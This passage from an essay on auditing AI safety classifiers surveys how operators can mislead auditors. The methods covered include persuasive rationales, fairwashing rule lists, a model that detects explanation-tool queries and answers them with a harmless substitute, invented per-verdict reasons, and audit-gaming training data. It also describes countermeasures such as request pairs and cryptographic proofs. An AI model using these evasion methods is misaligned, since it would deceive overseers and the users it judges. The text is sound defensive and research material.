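Suppose the rationales persuade reviewers to accept one in five of the wrong blocks in the sample. The reviewers will report 24 mistakes instead of 30, and the estimated error rate will fall to 6%. An operator could then improve its audit results by making the rationales more persuasive, even if the classifier made just as many mistakes.

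The simplest remedy is to hide the reasons until reviewers have decided. If reviewers must see some analysis, the GPT-3 study suggests that showing arguments for both verdicts could reduce the harm. ARBITER's pair of hypotheses could serve this purpose even if neither influenced its verdict.

### Operators with an interest in looking good

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes settings where everyone wants the same thing from those where the parties' interests conflict. A developer debugging a classifier wants true explanations, while a bank that may face a discrimination claim wants explanations that nobody can contest. An operator under audit is often in a position closer to the bank's, and researchers have shown several ways it could mislead an auditor.

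One is to publish a flattering summary of the model. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. Their program searches for rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules, and looks for low values of

(1 − β) × mismatch + β × unfairness + λK

Here, mismatch is the share of cases in which the list and the real model disagree. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions under the list, and K is the number of rules in it. The constants β and λ set the weights on unfairness and length. The program returns several lists, and a dishonest company can show the auditor whichever it prefers. On US census data and Florida criminal records, the program produced lists that closely matched the decisions of the models they imitated but were considerably fairer.

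An operator could publish a rule list that reproduces 97% of its classifier's verdicts under clause 4. If the other 3% are harmless questions containing "home address", the list omits the fault that the auditor is looking for. The auditor will miss it by reading the list alone, but can look for it by comparing the list's verdicts with the classifier's on requests that the operator did not select.

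A more elaborate deception targets the explanation tools. The altered inputs on which LIME and SHAP run a model often look unlike real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to recognise them and built a combined classifier:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

The model f made the real decisions, while ψ, a harmless model, handled only the explanation tools' queries. In two of the three datasets, f decided purely by race, and in the third, purely by gender. The paper reports that LIME and SHAP did not flag race or gender as important in any test case. The trick resembles the one Hsia and colleagues used to inflate deletion scores. An auditor trying to defeat it needs test requests that look like ordinary traffic, or access to the code and weights, where the detector is visible.

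### Why one explanation cannot expose a lie

An operator can also invent a new reason for each verdict. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. They prove that someone who receives one decision and one explanation from a remote service cannot detect the lie.

In the proof, the service decides with a classifier C that uses a forbidden feature. It then finds a classifier C′ that ignores the feature but gives the same decision for this person, and it explains C′ instead. The explanation applies to this person and fits the decision, so they have nothing to object to. A suitable C′ always exists. If the person was refused, for example, C′ could refuse everyone with exactly the same permitted features and admit everyone else. Half of all classifiers that ignore the feature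 would work, because each one that refuses this person has an exact opposite that admits them.

Comparing two decisions can expose a false reason that one decision alone cannot. If the bouncer refuses one person for white shoes but admits another who has the same shoes and matches on every other permitted feature, the shoes were not the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair and prove that every classifier that relies on a forbidden feature has at least one. For a safety classifier, the original Whitlock request and the question about which house she goes back to after work can form such a pair. Both should get the same verdict under clause 4, so opposite verdicts would show that something other than clause 4 made the difference.

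Finding a pair can take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records and gave test applicants other people's values for four sensitive features. Changing all four reversed 4.25% of decisions, while changing sex and marital status alone reversed 0.27%. They report that an auditor would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second for 99% confidence of finding a reversal. But those numbers give 99.9% confidence, and about 110 and 1,700 pairs would be enough for 99%. A service could also limit the number of queries. A search that finds no pair does not prove that none exists.

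The auditor must be able to choose the inputs. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) shows that a file of past decisions and explanations is not enough when inputs have many dimensions, as text does. Each explanation applies only to inputs very similar to the one it explains, and an ordinary file contains almost no such inputs.

### When every explanation is true

Bordt and colleagues make a broader objection, which applies even if the operator never lies. They argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so the operator can choose among many defensible explanations. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a refused applicant that double the income would have secured the loan. This may be true,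 but it hides that belonging to the favoured group would also have secured the loan.

Fixing the explanation method in advance narrows this choice but does not eliminate it. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain them differently even where they agreed. An operator could therefore train several equally accurate models and keep the one with the most convenient explanations. The method may also be uninformative. On a breast-cancer dataset, SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from its explanations of one trained on random labels.

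These experiments used tabular data and explanations computed after the decision. Bordt and colleagues expected that much of their criticism would not apply to models that are interpretable by design, though they knew of no research on such models where the parties have opposing interests.

| What the operator does | What can expose it |
|---|---|
| Publishes a flattering rule list | Verdicts on requests that the operator did not select |
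| Makes the classifier behave well on artificial inputs | Realistic test requests, or the code and weights |
| Invents a reason for each verdict | Pairs of requests chosen by the auditor |
| Chooses the most convenient true explanation | No kind of access does so reliably, but the auditor can compute other explanations |

### Proofs that an explanation came from the right model

An operator can also cheat by deciding with one model and explaining another. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) prevents this with two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights. It does not reveal the weights, but the operator cannot later claim that it came from different weights. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation on secret data was correct without revealing the data.

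The operator first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the classifier's weights. For each input, it returns the prediction, a LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. LIME relies on random samples, which a dishonest operator might choose to its own advantage, so the operator and the user each contribute a random number and neither controls the sampling.

A proof took up to about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check. But the neural networks had only two layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 weights, while the largest GuardReasoner has 8 billion. *NanoZK* (2026) extends proofs of a model's output to large language models, but proving an output takes less work than proving an explanation that requires hundreds of extra runs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge auditing for on-demand audits,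 where its guarantees justify the overhead.

The proof establishes that the operator ran LIME correctly on the committed model, but it does not make LIME faithful. In Blattner and Spiess's tests on complex credit models, LIME did little better than naming factors at random. The proof also does not help if the committed model is itself deceptive. The combined classifier from *Fooling LIME and SHAP* could pass, because the operator can commit to the whole classifier, including its detector. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to produce innocent explanations would pass, and they suggest proofs of training as the remedy. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides such proofs for XGBoost models.

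Proof that a model was trained honestly doesn't guarantee that it will perform as well in use as it did in the audit. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a developer who knows the audit data can forge training data so that an honestly trained model passes the audit and then fails in use. One of their models had over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. They propose testing on data that is independent of the model and its training data. For a safety classifier, the operator should therefore commit to the weights before the auditor draws the sample, and the auditor should not reuse requests that the operator has seen.

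Special hardware offers a weaker guarantee but requires less computation. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run the classifier's software in a protected area of a processor, which signs a statement of which program ran and what it returned. This increased running time by 34% on average, and the checks caught all 210 of the researchers' tampering attempts. Users have to trust the hardware or cloud company. In the experiments, the protected program called Llama Guard 3 through an outside service, so the signature covered the call but not the classifier's weights.

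Jin and colleagues stress that their system does not prove safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 0.56 on unsafe content, and a signature confirms its verdicts whether or not they are correct.

### The audit that remains

An auditor can still learn a lot about a classifier without trusting its stated reasons. The first step is to have people judge a sample of requests under the written policy, without seeing the classifier's verdicts or reasons. The sample should mix blocked and allowed requests so that reviewers can't guess the verdicts. Comparing the reviewers' decisions with the classifier's shows how often the classifier departs from the policy as the reviewers read it.

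The estimate depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If they wrongly object to 3% of the 370 correct blocks in the example, they will count about 11 correct blocks as mistakes, in addition to the 30 real ones. Having two people judge each request and a third settle disagreements removes many careless errors, but not a misreading that everyone shares. Allowed requests need larger samples because violations among them are usually rarer than mistakes among blocked requests. If one allowed request in 1,000 breaks the policy, a sample of 400 will contain no violations about two thirds of the time.

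The auditor can recover some of the missing information by breaking the errors down by clause. If reviewers record which clause each request comes closest to, the auditor may find that 24 of the 30 wrong blocks concern addresses, without relying on the classifier's reasons. This shows what the mistakes are about but not what causes them, so rewording clause 4 won't help if the classifier is reacting to a phrase. The figures for rarely used clauses will also be imprecise. If the sample contains ten blocks under a clause and one is wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 44%.

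Error rates by user group can reveal unfairness that individual records don't show. Suppose the auditor writes the same harmless requests in two dialects, and the classifier allows 90% in one and 70% in the other. The ratio is 0.78, just below the 0.8 threshold that Le Merrer and Trédan cite from a US rule of thumb for employment discrimination. At least 20% of the matched requests must have received opposite verdicts, so the auditor will soon find incoherent pairs. With ordinary traffic, a similar gap could arise because the groups ask for different things. Many operators also don't know which groups their users belong to.

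Pairs of requests that differ in one fact are the best substitute for a faithful reason. The earlier four-step test used them to check a stated reason, but the auditor can also use them without one. In the example, the auditor could rewrite the 24 wrongly blocked requests to avoid the phrase "home address" and run them again. If 20 now pass, the phrase very probably caused most of these mistakes. A faithful reason would have provided the same diagnosis, but here the auditor had to suspect the phrase first, and pairs can't rule out causes that nobody thought to test.

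The operator also needs to log the versions of the model and policy, the confidence threshold and the exact input for every verdict. The auditor can then check whether mistakes began with a particular update. The log does not explain the mistakes, and the operator could falsify it, though signing the records makes that harder. *KNOX* (2026) describes a system that signs a policy together with the inputs it came from, so that nobody can later substitute a more permissive policy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a scheme in which a provider commits to its training data and weights, and auditors can later request calculations on them, with proofs.

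The classifier and the requests users send it both change, so the auditor has to repeat the measurements. The auditor can run the same requests every month to detect changes in the classifier, and draw a fresh sample of traffic to detect changes in what users ask. The repeated set gradually becomes less useful if the operator can see it and train on it. Small changes are hard to detect. If the share of wrong blocks rises from 7.5% to 10%, two monthly samples of 400 will usually not reveal the change, and the auditor would need about 2,000 in each for an 80% chance of detecting it.

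### How bank supervisors handle opaque models

US bank supervisors have long dealt with models that nobody can fully explain. Their current approach is in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), an article by the law firm Orrick.

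The guidance divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. The guidance accepts that examining a model's theory may be impractical for some models, and suggests interpretability measures or comparison with other models instead. It also calls for "effective challenge" by experts who have enough knowledge, independence and standing to get the model changed. Banks should also validate vendor models, even if the vendor withholds the code.

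An audit of a safety classifier could copy most of this, using reviewers' decisions under the policy instead of later outcomes. Unlike loan repayments, those decisions are available for refusals too.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it could cover a bank's use of a classifier that only outputs a label, but probably not one that writes a rationale. Banks must still choose suitable controls for the systems it excludes.

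KPMG (2026) reported in April that the agencies planned to request information on AI models, including generative ones. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reported in September that state supervisors had given banks a clearer idea of how examiners may assess AI, including generative systems.

The guidance does not replace the duty to give reasons under ECOA, so good results from validation do not excuse an inaccurate notice.

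### Is it enough to measure the errors?

Bordt and colleagues give the strongest argument for relying on outcomes. To check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model, an examiner must be able to run inputs through the model. An examiner with that access can look for unfair or mistaken decisions directly, and the operator has no reason to offer explanations that reveal them. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise the examiner to ignore the operator's explanations and test the decisions. On this view, an operator gives the public what it needs if it blocks few requests wrongly and treats groups alike, whatever reasons the classifier gives.

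The argument works well for judging a system as a whole but is weaker on the claim that explanations become useless. An auditor can use a stated reason to predict other verdicts, and so to choose which inputs to try first. If the predictions fail, the auditor has learned that the operator's notices are false, which is itself a finding wherever the law requires accurate reasons. Bordt and colleagues also leave open whether running inputs through the system can reveal everything that matters legally.

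The opposing position is that operators owe people the actual reason for refusing them. A user cannot tell from a 7.5% error rate whether the classifier got their own request wrong. Bordt and colleagues themselves point out that a false explanation does not help people do better next time, and that a company could design one to prevent people from challenging a decision. They also mention the argument that public authorities undermine human dignity when they subject people to opaque decisions, especially as people cannot go elsewhere. If that is right, a false reason wrongs the person refused even when the refusal was correct, and making the classifier more accurate does not make up for it.

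The two sides disagree about what a reason is for. If its only purpose is to help find and correct errors, the operator can replace it with something that does this better, but statistics are no substitute if the person has a right to a reason. The case for such a right is most persuasive when a refusal deprives someone of a loan or an account they depend on, and less so when a user can rephrase a chatbot request in seconds.

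Human review can meet part of the demand. If the user with the tax question appeals and a reviewer decides the case afresh, the reviewer can give the reason for that decision. People do not always report their own reasons accurately, but the reviewer at least applied clause 4 deliberately and can answer questions about it. The user still has to decide whether to appeal without knowing why the classifier blocked the request. If the operator does not know why either, it should tell the user that an automated system blocked the request, that it cannot give a reliable reason, and how to reach a reviewer.
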